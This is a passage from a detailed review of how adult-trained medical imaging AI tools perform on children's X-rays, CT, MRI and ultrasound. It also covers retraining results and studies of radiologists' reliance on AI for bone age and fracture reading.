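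In the Korean X-rays, the adult threshold already gave a specificity of at least 97% for each finding, which left few false alarms to remove. In Freiburg, specificity was only 82.3%. Part of this difference arises because the Korean team set a separate threshold for each of four findings, whereas Freiburg's threshold applied to seven findings at once, and any one of them could trigger a false alarm. If a tool had a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of seven unrelated findings, it would wrongly flag 30% of healthy children. Freiburg's list also included enlarged hearts and widened mediastinums, which produced many of the false marks. The Korean team left both out of its 2024 study.

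Counting can't fully explain the difference, because specificity for consolidation alone was 97.9% in the Korean set and 85.4% in Freiburg. The patients and equipment differed, and the reference standards may have too. The Freiburg researchers point out that the Korean radiologist in the 2022 study could see the tool's output while judging the X-rays. A faint shadow that the tool marked could therefore count as a correct detection in one hospital and a false alarm in the other.

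Some of the mismatch may be unrelated to age. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, a study not specific to children, reports that lowering the threshold for detecting fluid around the lung raised an AI system's sensitivity from 46.8% to 87.2% in outpatients. Shin and colleagues also found that the best threshold for detecting this fluid was well below the default.

A hospital therefore can't simply switch its software to a "child setting" taken from one of these studies. At a threshold of 44.5, the tool would miss every infant pneumothorax it misses at 15, and perhaps more. The higher threshold also wouldn't prevent every false alarm, since the normal thymus in the 2022 paper scored 88.

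### Two pneumonia tests on the same images

Two other teams tested adult-trained research models on a public set of 5,856 chest X-rays of children aged 1 to 5 from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Of these X-rays, 4,273 showed pneumonia.

In a 2023 study reviewed by Laborie and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues used a model whose training images were over 95% adult. It had an AUC of 0.74, sensitivity of 79.8% and specificity of 67.7%. In *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics* (2024), Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues trained a network on adult X-rays, leaving out badly positioned images and those with several tubes or wires over the lungs. They also focused the training on the chest by first separating it from the rest of the image. The network's AUC was 0.95 on adults and 0.82 on the Guangzhou children.

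The two models were right on 76.5% and 75% of the children's X-rays. Because 73% of the images show pneumonia, software that diagnosed it in every child would have done almost as well. The high share of pneumonia also explains why 87% of the first model's pneumonia diagnoses were correct. If only 10% of the children had pneumonia, and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 22% of those diagnoses would be correct.

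The same effect makes the model look worse at detecting viral pneumonia, for which its positive predictive value was 70%. The published figures imply that it detected the same proportion of viral cases as of all pneumonia cases.

Age alone may not account for the drop from 0.95 to 0.82. The adult test images came from the same collections as the network's training images, while the children's came from a hospital whose images were not used in training. A fairer comparison would also test the network on adults from a new hospital.

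Both teams used the same images, so their results are not two independent confirmations. Any peculiarity in how the Guangzhou hospital took, selected or labelled its X-rays could have affected both models. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues had no information on each child's age or sex, so they could not check whether the network did worse on one-year-olds than on five-year-olds. The set contains no infants under 1.

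In their review, Laborie and colleagues report that models trained on children have reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on these images. But Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues note that the competing models they examined were both trained and tested on this dataset. The high scores may partly reflect training on images from the same hospital, so they don't show how much training on children would help at other hospitals.

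### Newer models

Newer models still perform worse on children. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, compared two conventional neural networks with six foundation models, which had already learned general visual features from large image collections. They adapted all eight using only adult chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays from other adults and on PediCXR, the Vietnamese collection of children's X-rays. The average AUC across five diagnostic categories was about 0.92 in adults and 0.78 in children, and every model's AUC fell by more than 0.10.

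Adjusting more of a model's internal settings during training on adult X-rays improved results on children on average, though not for every model. The models that did best on adults did not necessarily have the smallest drop in performance on children. A hospital therefore can't choose the safest tool for children by comparing scores on adults.

Some of the loss may come from the labels. The adult training set counted a disease as present if any of three radiologists reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. One of the five categories was "other diseases", which can cover different conditions in adults and children. The models tested were research models, not commercial products.

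### The case for repurposing adult tools

The Freiburg researchers argue that adult tools could help children until dedicated ones become available. Few companies develop AI for children, because the market is smaller, the rules for research are stricter, and both children's images and the specialists to label them are scarce. Testing an existing tool requires far fewer images than training a new one, as Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues also point out, and changing a threshold requires no retraining. Waiting for a perfect tool also has drawbacks, especially in hospitals with no paediatric radiologist. The Freiburg team's results partly support this argument for school-age children, in whom the tool detected 86% of disease and correctly cleared 90% of children without it.

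The argument is much weaker for infants. The Freiburg team excluded children under 2 because their anatomy and diseases differ, and the Korean studies found most of the errors in that age group. The team also removed 42 of its original 1,000 X-rays for poor quality, including strong rotation and motion blur. Both are common in young children, so the tool might do worse on a hospital's routine X-rays.

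Rare diseases are another difficulty. The Freiburg tool marked a bone cancer in a 10-year-old's rib with a score of 73, but labelled it as consolidation, fibrosis (scarring) and a nodule, the closest categories it had. It also marked a malformation of blood and lymph vessels in a 4-year-old's chest wall as consolidation and fluid. The researchers see these cases as a reason to let AI detect abnormalities and leave the interpretation to an expert. An expert might well recognise the mistake, but in hospitals without one, which most need the tool's help, a doctor could treat the child for pneumonia.

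Even common diseases can look different in children. The Freiburg researchers warn that their results do not extend to tuberculosis, which has different signs on children's X-rays. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports that adult-trained systems had a sensitivity as low as 19% for tuberculosis in children. Muringathuparambil and colleagues describe a confirmed case in which MedGemma detected a shadow in the upper left lung but did not identify the cavity in it or suggest tuberculosis. Because of failures like this, they argue that developers should design tools for children from the start instead of adapting adult ones.

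## Adult-trained tools tested on children's CT, MRI, ultrasound and spine images

The review by Laborie and colleagues covers adult-trained tools tested on children's CT, MRI, ultrasound and spine images, as well as chest X-rays. The reviewers searched four databases for work published between January 2014 and June 2025, screened 5,642 abstracts and kept 20 studies. To qualify, a study had to run an adult model on images of patients under 21 without retraining it first, and report its accuracy in numbers. Half tested commercial products, and all used stored images. The studies were too varied to pool, so the reviewers described each result and compared it with an adult figure where they could find one. By their count, 18 of the 20 found worse performance in children.

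Those 18 results are not all independent, because several teams tested the same children. The reviewers found three groups of patients that appear in more than one paper, which left 16 separate datasets. Their tables suggest more overlap. Two pneumonia studies used the same X-rays from Guangzhou, two organ-outlining studies used the same 359 public CT scans, and two lung-outlining studies appear to share 161 X-rays. Counting each of these pairs once would leave about 13 datasets.

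The comparison with adults is often weak too. Many teams never tested their tool on adults, so the adult figure comes from other studies, whose scans, diseases and reference standards may have differed. In a few cases the children's result isn't clearly worse. One program for measuring spine fractures had a sensitivity of 80% in children, within the 71% to 100% quoted for such programs in adults. However, the reviewers point out that some unfavourable results may never have been published.

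A fairer test runs the same tool on both adults and children from hospitals that did not supply its training images. Few of the 20 studies did this. Two that came close examined lung nodules and abdominal organs.

### Lung nodules on CT

Hardie and colleagues compared how well two nodule-finding programs trained on adults worked on children and on other adults. The 59 children, aged 4 to 17, had known or suspected cancer and a total of 288 nodules between 3 and 30 mm across. FlyerScan is a traditional program that uses features its developers chose, while MONAI is a neural network. The table shows their results, as Laborie and colleagues report them, alongside those of a commercial Siemens tool. Salman, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested that tool on 30 adolescents aged 12 to 18 in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence for pediatric pulmonary nodule detection*.

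| Program | Sensitivity in adults | Sensitivity in children |
|---|---|---|
| FlyerScan | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| MONAI | 95.5% | 53.1% |
| Siemens tool, 1 mm slices | 68–100% in earlier studies | 39% |
| Siemens tool, 3 mm slices | 68–100% in earlier studies | 26% |

A hospital that compared the two programs on adult scans would have chosen the neural network, which was the worse of the two for children.

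Hardie and colleagues attributed the decline to the small size of children's nodules, which were about half as wide as the adults'. But on the same children's scans, one program dropped 15.5 percentage points and the other dropped 42.4. Small nodules may be the cause, but how much they affect a program evidently depends on how it was built.

The adolescents' scans allow a rough estimate of how much nodule size explains the gap in sensitivity between adolescents and adults. On 1 mm slices, excluding nodules smaller than the Siemens tool was designed to detect raised its sensitivity from 39% to 68%. That closes the whole gap if the comparison is with the lowest adult figure, 68%, and just under half if it is with the highest, 100%. On 3 mm slices, sensitivity rose from 26% to 49%, which closes between about a third and a little over half of the gap. The ranges are wide because nobody ran the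 tool on comparable adults.

One of Salman's co-authors worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes the tool, but results this poor give little reason to suspect bias in its favour.

Lowering the radiation dose seems to reduce detection more in tools that find more nodules to begin with. When Salman and colleagues simulated lower doses, the Siemens tool did no worse, possibly because it was already missing about three-quarters of the nodules. A later study by Hardie's team used real scans from 73 patients aged 4 to 20, each scanned at a higher and a lower dose during the same visit. According to Applied Radiology's *CAD May Decrease Sensitivity of Pediatric Low-Dose Lung CT Scans*, FlyerScan and MONAI detected fewer nodules at the low dose, and the drop was larger for nodules under 5 mm.

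### Organs on CT

In *Children Are Not Small Adults*, Chatterjee, Kanhere and colleagues (2024) tested TotalSegmentator, an adult-trained program that outlines organs on CT, on scans from 300 adults and 359 children. The average Dice score was 0.81 in adults and 0.73 in children. Both sets of scans came from outside the program's training data, so the usual loss of accuracy on unfamiliar scans is a less likely explanation for the children's lower score than it is for most of the chest X-ray results.

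The average conceals a very uneven pattern. Four organs had lower scores in children:

| Organ | Dice score in adults | Dice score in children |
|---|---|---|
| Right adrenal gland | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Left adrenal gland | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Duodenum (first part of the small bowel) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Pancreas | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Averaged over the 11 organs in the study, these four declines come to about 0.08, the entire difference between adults and children. A clinician who needed only the liver outlined might see no problem.

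Dice scores are lower for small organs partly because of how the score is calculated. If a program draws every outline 1 mm inside the organ's true edge, a round organ 40 mm across scores 0.92, while one 10 mm across scores 0.68. An outline with the same error will therefore score lower in a toddler than in an adult.

Size also affects the program directly. In *Unlocking Robust Segmentation Across All Age Groups via Continual Learning*, Liu, Valanarasu and colleagues (2024) found that TotalSegmentator's average score was 0.53 at ages 0 to 3 and 0.84 in adults. When they enlarged the children's scans by a factor of 1.5 before running the program, the score for the youngest rose to 0.67, closing a little under half of the gap. Enlargement had almost no effect on the score for 13- to 16-year-olds, whose bodies are closer to adult size. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the adult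 scans came from the collection used to build TotalSegmentator.

An adult-trained model can look acceptable when its scores are averaged over children of all ages. A conference abstract by Kumar, McIntosh and colleagues, *Are paediatric-specific neural network models needed for auto-segmentation of organs*, reported average scores of 0.71 to 0.84 for different organs in children, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 in adults, and called the model "satisfactory" for children. The group's full paper, *Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets* (2024), split the children by age and found that the adult-trained model averaged below 0.5 for the bladder and the spleen at ages 0 to 2.

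Laborie and colleagues give the range for that age group as 0.07 to 0.65. This seems to conflict with the paper's summary, which describes performance on the liver and kidneys as consistent across ages. The range may cover only the organs on which the model did badly. Either way, the model scored poorly on the bladder and spleen. Laborie and colleagues also found no significant difference between CT scanners, so equipment is less likely to explain the gap.

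These papers' results are similar partly because they come from some of the same children. Chatterjee's and Liu's teams both used the public collection of 359 children's scans, and Kumar's team used it along with 100 scans from an Australian hospital. Kirscher, Faisan and colleagues (2025), in *PSAT*, provide a useful check because they also tested models on 50 children from a separate collection at their hospital in France. An adult-trained model outlined the bladder with a Dice score of 0.92 in adults and 0.66 in both the public collection and the French children.

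### Brain MRI

The two brain studies in the review had opposite results. Lhermitte and colleagues trained three networks to outline stroke damage in adults, then ran them on 40 scans of 20 children aged 1 to 4 whose strokes had led to cerebral palsy. The best network's Dice score fell from 0.79 in adults to 0.57 in children, and the other two networks' scores fell from 0.68 to 0.48 and from 0.54 to 0.40.

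Age is only one possible cause, because the adult test scans came from the same collection as the training scans, which would have raised the adult scores. Each child was also scanned twice, before and after a course of movement therapy, and the researchers derived the second reference outline from the first. The 40 scans therefore carry little more information than 20 would.

Bermudez and colleagues tested SLANT, an adult-trained program that divides the whole brain into regions, on children aged 2 to 4. Without adaptation, it scored 0.82, higher than the 0.715 to 0.76 that the review quotes for adults. However, the reviewers do not count this study among their two exceptions.

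The result is weak evidence that the program works better on children. The team had scans of 30 children and kept a fifth of them, or six, for testing. An expert made the reference outlines by correcting the output of another automatic method. If SLANT makes similar mistakes to that method, and the expert left some of them uncorrected, its score would be too high. The study does show that comparing scores from different sets of scans can establish little. A score of 0.82 against 0.76 is not enough to conclude that toddlers' brains are easier to outline, and a difference of the same size in the other direction deserves equal caution.

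### Spine fractures

Three papers by Alqahtani and colleagues, published between 2017 and 2020, tested software that measures the height of each vertebra to detect fractures. The software is older than most tools discussed here, and because it is only semi-automated, its results also depend on the operator. The results often differed when different people used it on the same images, or when one person used it on them twice.

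| Study | Images | Software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 137 children | SpineAnalyzer, 6 points per vertebra | 18% | 97% |
| 2019 | 50 children | SpineAnalyzer | 26–31% | – |
| 2019 | The same 50 children | AVERT, 33 points per vertebra | 36–41% | – |
| 2020 | 420 bone-density scans | AVERT | 80% | 90% |

AVERT's sensitivity doubled between 2019 and 2020, but the software may not be the reason. In the two earlier studies, three paediatric radiologists agreed on which vertebrae were fractured, using a method based on appearance. In 2020, a single radiologist used a scoring system that, like the software, relies on lost height, so their results would tend to agree. The patients also differed. In the 2020 study, 90% had brittle bone disease, and they may have had more severe fractures, which are easier to detect.

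Even in 2020, the software missed 54% of mild fractures and wrongly reported a mild fracture in 8% of vertebrae without one. Normal wedge-shaped vertebrae caused false alarms, as expected from children's anatomy, but a child with a mild fracture was far more likely to get a wrong result than a child without one. The upper chest spine was a particular problem because it shows up poorly on these images, and children are more likely to have fractures there, according to the 2017 paper.

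### Thyroid nodules and head and neck outlines

The reviewers' two exceptions are a thyroid tool and a program for radiotherapy planning. The thyroid tool, AI-Thyroid, estimates from ultrasound images whether a nodule is cancerous. Ha and colleagues tested it on 128 young patients in South Korea and the United States. Its AUC was 0.913 to 0.929, close to the 0.922 to 0.938 that earlier studies had reported in adults. The AUC stayed high in both countries, although 41% of the nodules were cancerous in one group and 18% in the other.

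A different adult-trained algorithm did less well. Yang and colleagues tested it for *Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults* (2022), using 139 nodules from patients aged 21 or younger. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, almost the same as in adults, but its specificity was 36.1%, compared with 52% in adults. Converting the percentages into nodules makes the trade-off easier to judge:

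| | Cancers detected, of 56 | False alarms, of 83 benign nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 49 | 53 |
| Radiologists, on average | About 33 | About 17 |

The algorithm found about 16 more cancers than the radiologists but raised 36 more false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Yang's team considered high sensitivity valuable in children because a small or slow-growing cancer has decades to spread. The study included only nodules diagnosed by biopsy or surgery, and 40% of them were cancer. In an ordinary clinic, where cancer is rarer, the algorithm would raise many more false alarms for each additional cancer it found.

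The two thyroid studies don't contradict each other, since they tested different algorithms and an AUC doesn't reflect where a developer has set the threshold. They also provide little evidence about small children, because the patients' average age was 15.5 in one study and the median was 17.5 in the other.

The second exception is the commercial outlining program tested by Chen and colleagues, who found it no worse on 26 children than on adults when patients lay in standard positions. It produced usable outlines for 13 of the 16 organs it covers. With so few children, however, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a moderate one, and the team did not publish the children's scores separately.

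### What retraining recovers and what it costs

Training on children's scans recovers most of the lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained the same type of network on different mixtures of scans and compared the Dice scores.

| Training scans | Ages 0–3 | Ages 10–12 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Children only | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Adults first, then children | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
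| Adults first, then children plus a quarter of the adult scans | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Adults and children together | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

In the third row, a network that had learned to outline adult organs well was trained further on children alone. It then did hardly better on adults than a network that had never been trained on them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because this training doesn't penalise changes that make the network worse on adults. Mixing in some adult scans adds that penalty, and in this experiment a quarter of the adult scans was enough.

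A model retrained on children's scans can perform worse on adults, and the loss varies by organ. When Kirscher and colleagues retrained an adult model this way, its score on adults fell by 13 points out of 100 for the oesophagus, by 9 for the gallbladder, and to zero for the prostate. A two-year-old's prostate has a volume of about 3 cubic centimetres, a tenth of the adult volume in the paper's illustration, so the retrained model had learned from prostates very different from an adult's. Including adult scans in the retraining data prevented the loss. A hospital that treats both children and adults would need to retest an update designed for children on its adult patients, organ by organ.

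Retraining a tool on children doesn't always lower its adult score much. When Bermudez and colleagues retrained SLANT on children alone, its score on children rose from 0.82 to 0.90, and its adult score fell only from 0.715 to 0.698.

Developers can also improve performance on children without using any children's scans. Kirscher and colleagues trained a model on adult scans after randomly shrinking the organs by up to half their volume. The score for children's bladders rose from 0.66 to 0.80 in the public collection and to 0.84 in the French one, with no loss of performance on adults. But shrinking an adult organ does not reproduce a child's anatomy, and models trained on real children's scans generally did better.

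The number of children's scans a developer needs depends on the task. Modanwal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma*, trained a network on just 56 CT scans of children with hepatoblastoma, a rare liver cancer of early childhood. It scored 0.86 on 48 other children, while a public model trained on adults with liver tumours scored 0.55. The adult model was trained on different tumours as well as older patients, so the gap can't be attributed to age alone. This distinction hardly matters to a hospital, because a toddler with a liver tumour probably has hepatoblastoma.

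Most of these gains need the same caution as the results of the pneumonia models trained on Guangzhou X-rays, because the test scans usually came from the collection used for retraining. Kirscher and colleagues saw a sign of this problem when technical settings taken from the public children's collection, such as image resolution, improved results on that collection but had mixed effects on the French children's scans. AuntMinnie describes a more encouraging result at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, where models trained on public data and then fine-tuned on the hospital's own young patients performed best on outside scans too.

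A hospital that buys a commercial tool usually can't retrain it. It can restrict the tool to certain ages and findings or, if the company allows it, change the threshold, though tools that draw outlines may not have one.

### General-purpose models

Muringathuparambil and colleagues tested MedGemma 4B-it, a model with about four billion parameters that accepts both images and text, at a health-AI event in Africa. The model was reliable on clear cases of pneumonia with an adult pattern, but its answers varied more on children's X-rays from a lower-income setting. These tests give little support to the idea that such models could avoid the problem of narrow training by learning from a much wider range of material.

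These illustrative cases don't show that age caused the model's errors, because it failed to name tuberculosis on both a child's X-ray and an adult's X-ray with classic signs of the disease.

The researchers note that the model missed the tuberculosis and the fluid around an infant's heart when they gave it no explicit clinical context. It might have done better if the request had mentioned what the doctor suspected, but a doctor who names a diagnosis in the request can't treat the answer as an independent opinion. An accuracy study would have to keep the same request wording and model version across a large, unselected series of children's scans. The results for MedGemma 4B-it may not hold for a larger or later model.

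### From a wrong output to a harmed child

A low score does not translate directly into harm, because the nodule studies measured the share of nodules detected, and a patient may have several. Suppose the Siemens tool has a 39% chance of marking each nodule, independently of the others. It would then have a 92% chance of marking at least one nodule in an adolescent with five, and a 39% chance in an adolescent with one. The patient with five nodules will probably get a radiologist's full attention whatever the tool misses, although an incomplete count could still lead a surgeon to leave a nodule behind. If the tool misses the other patient's only nodule, the radiologist has to find it unaided.

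The position of an error in an outline may matter more than its size. If a radiotherapy program leaves out part of a kidney on the side far from the beam, the effect on the planned dose could be negligible, while a small error next to the tumour could be serious. The Dice score does not account for an error's position. Obvious failures may also be safer than subtle ones, because a planner will notice a missing organ and draw it by hand, which takes time, but may accept a plausible outline that is a few millimetres out.

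Tests on stored images leave out the last step, in which somebody accepts, corrects or ignores the tool's output. They also can't measure how often hospitals use adult-trained tools on children. Laborie and colleagues found no studies of triage software in children, even though the American College of Radiology had warned in 2022 that such software could move children's urgent scans down the queue. The harm would come from delay, and measuring it would require knowing when radiologists opened each scan, with and without the software.

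## Clinicians reading children's images with AI

No published experiment appears to have deliberately given clinicians wrong AI advice on children's images. The closest evidence comes from studies in which clinicians read children's X-rays with an AI tool that made its own mistakes. Most of these studies concern bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is, or broken bones. Developers had trained the tools on children's images or obtained approval to sell them for use in children, so overreliance in these studies is largely separate from the problem of using tools trained on adults.

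### Why bone age suits AI

Doctors use bone age to investigate growth and hormone disorders and to predict a child's adult height. In the Greulich and Pyle method, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the left hand and wrist with an atlas of standard images and chooses the closest match. In the Tanner-Whitehouse method, the radiologist scores particular features of the bones. Chang, Chou and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists’ bone age assessment accuracy* (2025) that both methods are slow and that radiologists using them often disagree.

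Estimating bone age was one of the earliest medical uses of AI, partly because the input is one image and the answer is one number. Developers also had plenty of children's images, which are usually scarce. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released more than 14,000 hand X-rays for a competition, according to *The promise and limitations of artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal imaging*.

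Whether the software saves time depends on how a hospital installs it. Thodberg, Thodberg and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, surveyed European users of BoneXpert, a program designed to replace the radiologist in reading bone age. The share of respondents who took more than two minutes per reading fell from 86% before they had the program to 21% afterwards. Only 34% of those invited replied, and the survey team included staff of the program's maker. A hospital described in *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (2022) saved no significant time with a commercial bone-age tool, probably because radiologists had to send each examination to it by hand.

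### A randomised trial at six centres

In 2021, David Eng of Stanford University and colleagues published a randomised trial of AI-assisted bone-age reading during routine work. At six US centres, 93 radiologists read 792 examinations with the AI's estimate and 739 without it. They knew the estimate came from AI and could accept or change it. The reference standard was the opinion of four experts. Ridley (2021) gives the main results in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*.

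| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| Wrong by more than 12 months | 13.0% | 9.3% |
| Wrong by more than 24 months | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |

The average improvement was about 18 days. In an accompanying editorial, the radiologist David Rubin thought this was unlikely to matter clinically. The fall in large errors is more useful. Based on the percentages, about 13 of the 739 unaided readings were wrong by more than two years, compared with only 4 of the 792 aided ones.

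At one of the six centres, AI made the readings less accurate. The radiologists there were better than those at the other centres, and they more often made an accurate AI estimate worse, so they would have been more accurate if they had relied on the AI more.

The trial's averages don't separate out the examinations on which the AI was badly wrong, but Ridley reproduces one. The AI put a boy's bone age at 126 months, the experts put it at 100.5, and the radiologist, who had not seen the AI's estimate, put it at 105. Accepting the AI's estimate would have increased the radiologist's error from 4.5 months to 25.5. For a girl whose bone age the experts put at 41 months, the AI's estimate of 46 was closer than the unaided radiologist's 69. Errors of more than two years became rarer with AI, so it probably prevented more of them than it caused. It is unclear whether the four that remained came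 from radiologists who followed the AI.

The trial provides limited evidence about other hospitals. All the radiologists already interpreted children's bone-age examinations, and the researchers excluded any examination that a trainee had read first, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*. The AI may also have had an advantage at these centres. Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times* reports that the AI's training images came from the participating institutions, though Ridley says they came from the RSNA competition. If Radiology Business is right, the trial was not an external validation.

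### Six radiologists in Taipei

Chang's team found a much larger benefit in a smaller experiment. Six radiologists read 200 X-rays of patients aged 1 to 19 with and without AI, over four periods of four weeks each. The AI alone had an average error of 3.1 months. The table converts the published errors from years to months.

| Radiologist | Average error without AI | Average error with AI | AI estimates rejected, of 200 | Readings improved / worsened by a year or more |
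|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior 1 | 8.4 months | 4.2 months | 65 | 39 / 4 |
| Senior 2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 65 | 19 / 1 |
| Mid-level 1 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 23 | 26 / 12 |
| Mid-level 2 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 55 | 20 / 2 |
| Junior 1 | 9.5 | 3.6 | 18 | 49 / 1 |
| Junior 2 | 10.9 | 7.2 | 27 | 48 / 1 |

Large improvements far outnumbered large deteriorations. (The paper reports 28 worsened readings in total, but its individual counts add up to 21.) Some changes in both directions probably had nothing to do with the AI, because a radiologist may read the same X-ray differently the second time. The researchers did not measure how often that happened.

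Chang and colleagues conclude that less experienced radiologists were more prone to automation bias because the juniors rejected the AI's estimates least often, but their results don't establish this. The AI was more accurate than any of the six radiologists, so accepting its estimate was usually the right decision, and the junior who rejected the fewest estimates made the smallest errors. Overreliance would show up in readings of X-rays that the AI misjudged, but the researchers did not analyse these separately. The two juniors each had only one reading that became much worse with AI, while the mid-level radiologist who was best without AI had twelve.

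How often radiologists mark "agree" may also be a poor measure of how much they defer to the AI. The second junior radiologist disagreed with only 27 estimates but had more than twice the AI's average error, so this radiologist probably often marked "agree" and then entered a different number.

The radiologists rejected the AI's estimates most often in younger children. Of 253 disagreements, 147 involved children aged 8 or under, and 79 of those involved children aged 3 or under. Chang and colleagues cite a survey in which radiologists reported less confidence in judging bone age in these age groups. Low confidence therefore did not simply lead them to accept the AI's estimates, although they may have had good reason to object if those estimates were worse in small children.

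The experiment probably overstates how well the AI would perform elsewhere. Two experts supplied the reference standard, and a senior paediatric radiologist and a senior paediatric endocrinologist at the hospital assigned the bone ages of the Taiwanese training images. If these were the same two people, the AI had learned to predict the opinions that later counted as correct. Radiologists who moved their estimates towards the AI's would then seem more accurate even where the experts were wrong. The same concern applies to most bone-age AI, and Rubin argued that developers should stop treating radiologists' opinions as the truth.

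It is also unclear whether radiologists can improve on the estimates of a good bone-age tool. All six radiologists in Taipei did worse with the AI than the AI did alone, but in an earlier study by Tajmir and colleagues, summarised in *The promise and limitations of artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal imaging*, radiologists with AI did better than the AI alone. Even a radiologist who does not improve the estimate may notice a fracture or malformation that the bone-age program is not designed to detect.

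### A trial with shuffled answers

The same Taipei hospital has registered a trial that would fill the gap in the evidence. *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Bone Age Assessment* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) aims to measure how automation bias affects radiologists of different seniority. The radiologists read 200 X-rays, some with the AI's true estimates and others with fake ones made by shuffling the true estimates among patients. They don't know that any are fake. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial records, the last reading for the main outcome was due in February 2026. The record was last updated that April and lists no results.

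Shuffling produces errors that may be too easy to spot. If the patients' bone ages were spread evenly between 1 and 19 years, a shuffled estimate would be wrong by six years on average, and a radiologist might see a toddler's hand labelled as a teenager's. In the simulation with written breast cases, senior residents easily rejected very implausible advice. Estimates wrong by 18 months would be a harder test, and closer to the 25.5-month error in the six-centre trial.

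Like the first mammography experiment, the registered trial has no readings without AI, so by itself it can't measure the harm of wrong advice. If the X-rays are the same 200 that Chang and colleagues used, their unaided readings could serve as a rough baseline.

Until results from children's images appear, the argument that wrong AI advice misleads people reading children's scans rests on experiments with adult images. It is reasonable to expect the same kinds of error with children, but the adult experiments can't establish how often they occur.

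### Correct fracture readings that AI overturned

Some fracture studies record the clinician's answer before and after the clinician sees the AI's result. Ziegner, Pape and colleagues tested three residents at the university hospital in Leipzig, Germany, for *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025). Two were training in paediatric surgery and had three and six months' experience of reading children's X-rays, and the third was a radiology resident with two years' experience.

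The residents read 1,672 examinations of children aged 2 to 17 who had come to the emergency department with an injury. They knew each child's history and symptoms. They recorded a diagnosis, then gave a second answer after seeing the output of RBFracture, a commercial tool that draws boxes around suspected fractures and adds a question mark if its confidence is low.

| | AI alone | Residents without AI | Residents with AI |
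|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 83% | 90.7% | 92.4% |

AI led the three residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of readings (roughly 206) and to change a correct one to a wrong one in 1.5% (roughly 75). Sensitivity rose by 5.7 percentage points for one resident but only 1.9 for another.

The tool's sensitivity and specificity imply that it was wrong on about 215 examinations, or about 645 readings by the three residents. If all 75 changes from a correct to an incorrect diagnosis came from those examinations, the residents abandoned a correct answer in roughly 12% of the readings where the AI was wrong. The rate must be higher among readings that began correctly, because the residents would have misread some of these examinations even without the AI.

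That is a smaller effect than in several of the adult experiments, perhaps because the residents had already committed to an answer. They also knew where the child was in pain, so they could check the tool's marks against that. The tool also put the question mark on 90% of its false alarms. The smaller effect therefore isn't necessarily due to the X-rays being of children.

The residents seem to have sensed some of their mistakes. When AI led them to change a diagnosis, their initial confidence had been low, averaging between 1.4 and 2.1 on a four-point scale. For two of the three residents, confidence then fell significantly further when they replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. At work, a resident with such doubts could ask a senior colleague, but the study did not test whether they would.

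One weakness is that the residents gave each second answer immediately after the first, so they might have corrected some mistakes simply by looking again. *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection*, a review of 11 studies, rates an earlier experiment by Nguyen and colleagues at high risk of bias for this reason. In that experiment, another tool, BoneView, raised junior radiologists' sensitivity by 10.3 points and specificity by 0.7. Ziegner and colleagues add that the Nguyen study was not independent of the manufacturer and did not use an ordinary series of patients. The smaller gain in their own study is probably a better guide to practice.

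### AI on alternate nights

*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026), a later study at the Leipzig hospital, tested whether better readings lead to better care. The researchers switched on a tool called TechCare Kids every second day for six months. Junior surgical residents used it outside normal working hours on patients aged 2 to 18. The next day, at least two paediatric radiologists checked every X-ray and recalled any child whose diagnosis needed correcting.

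With AI, 15 of 262 diagnoses (5.7%) needed correction, compared with 35 of 405 (8.6%) without it. This difference could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a 63% reduction in the risk of a correction to a 19% increase. Corrections substantially changed treatment for one child in the AI group and eight in the other group, a difference that could also be due to chance. The residents were no more confident with AI, did not consult seniors significantly less often and did not discharge patients sooner.

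The comparison was not fully random because hardware and network failures left the tool unavailable on about 16 days, and the researchers counted examinations from those days in the group without AI. Only 44% of eligible patients took part. Because the residents gave no separate answer before seeing the AI's result, the study can't show how many of the 15 errors the AI caused. Deffaa and colleagues doubt that a larger trial in a similar hospital would be worth the effort, since serious errors there are so rare. That seems sound as a judgement about the tool's benefit, but it doesn't settle whether the tool causes harm.

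### What a tool made for children does not solve

A fracture program approved for use in children can still misread growing bones. Ziegner and colleagues count 14 programs with European approval for adults, four of which, including RBFracture, are also explicitly approved for children. Growth plates and nearby centres of bone growth accounted for more than half of RBFracture's false alarms. One would expect this mistake from a tool trained on adults. The researchers don't report how many children's images the developers used, so it is unclear whether more would have helped.

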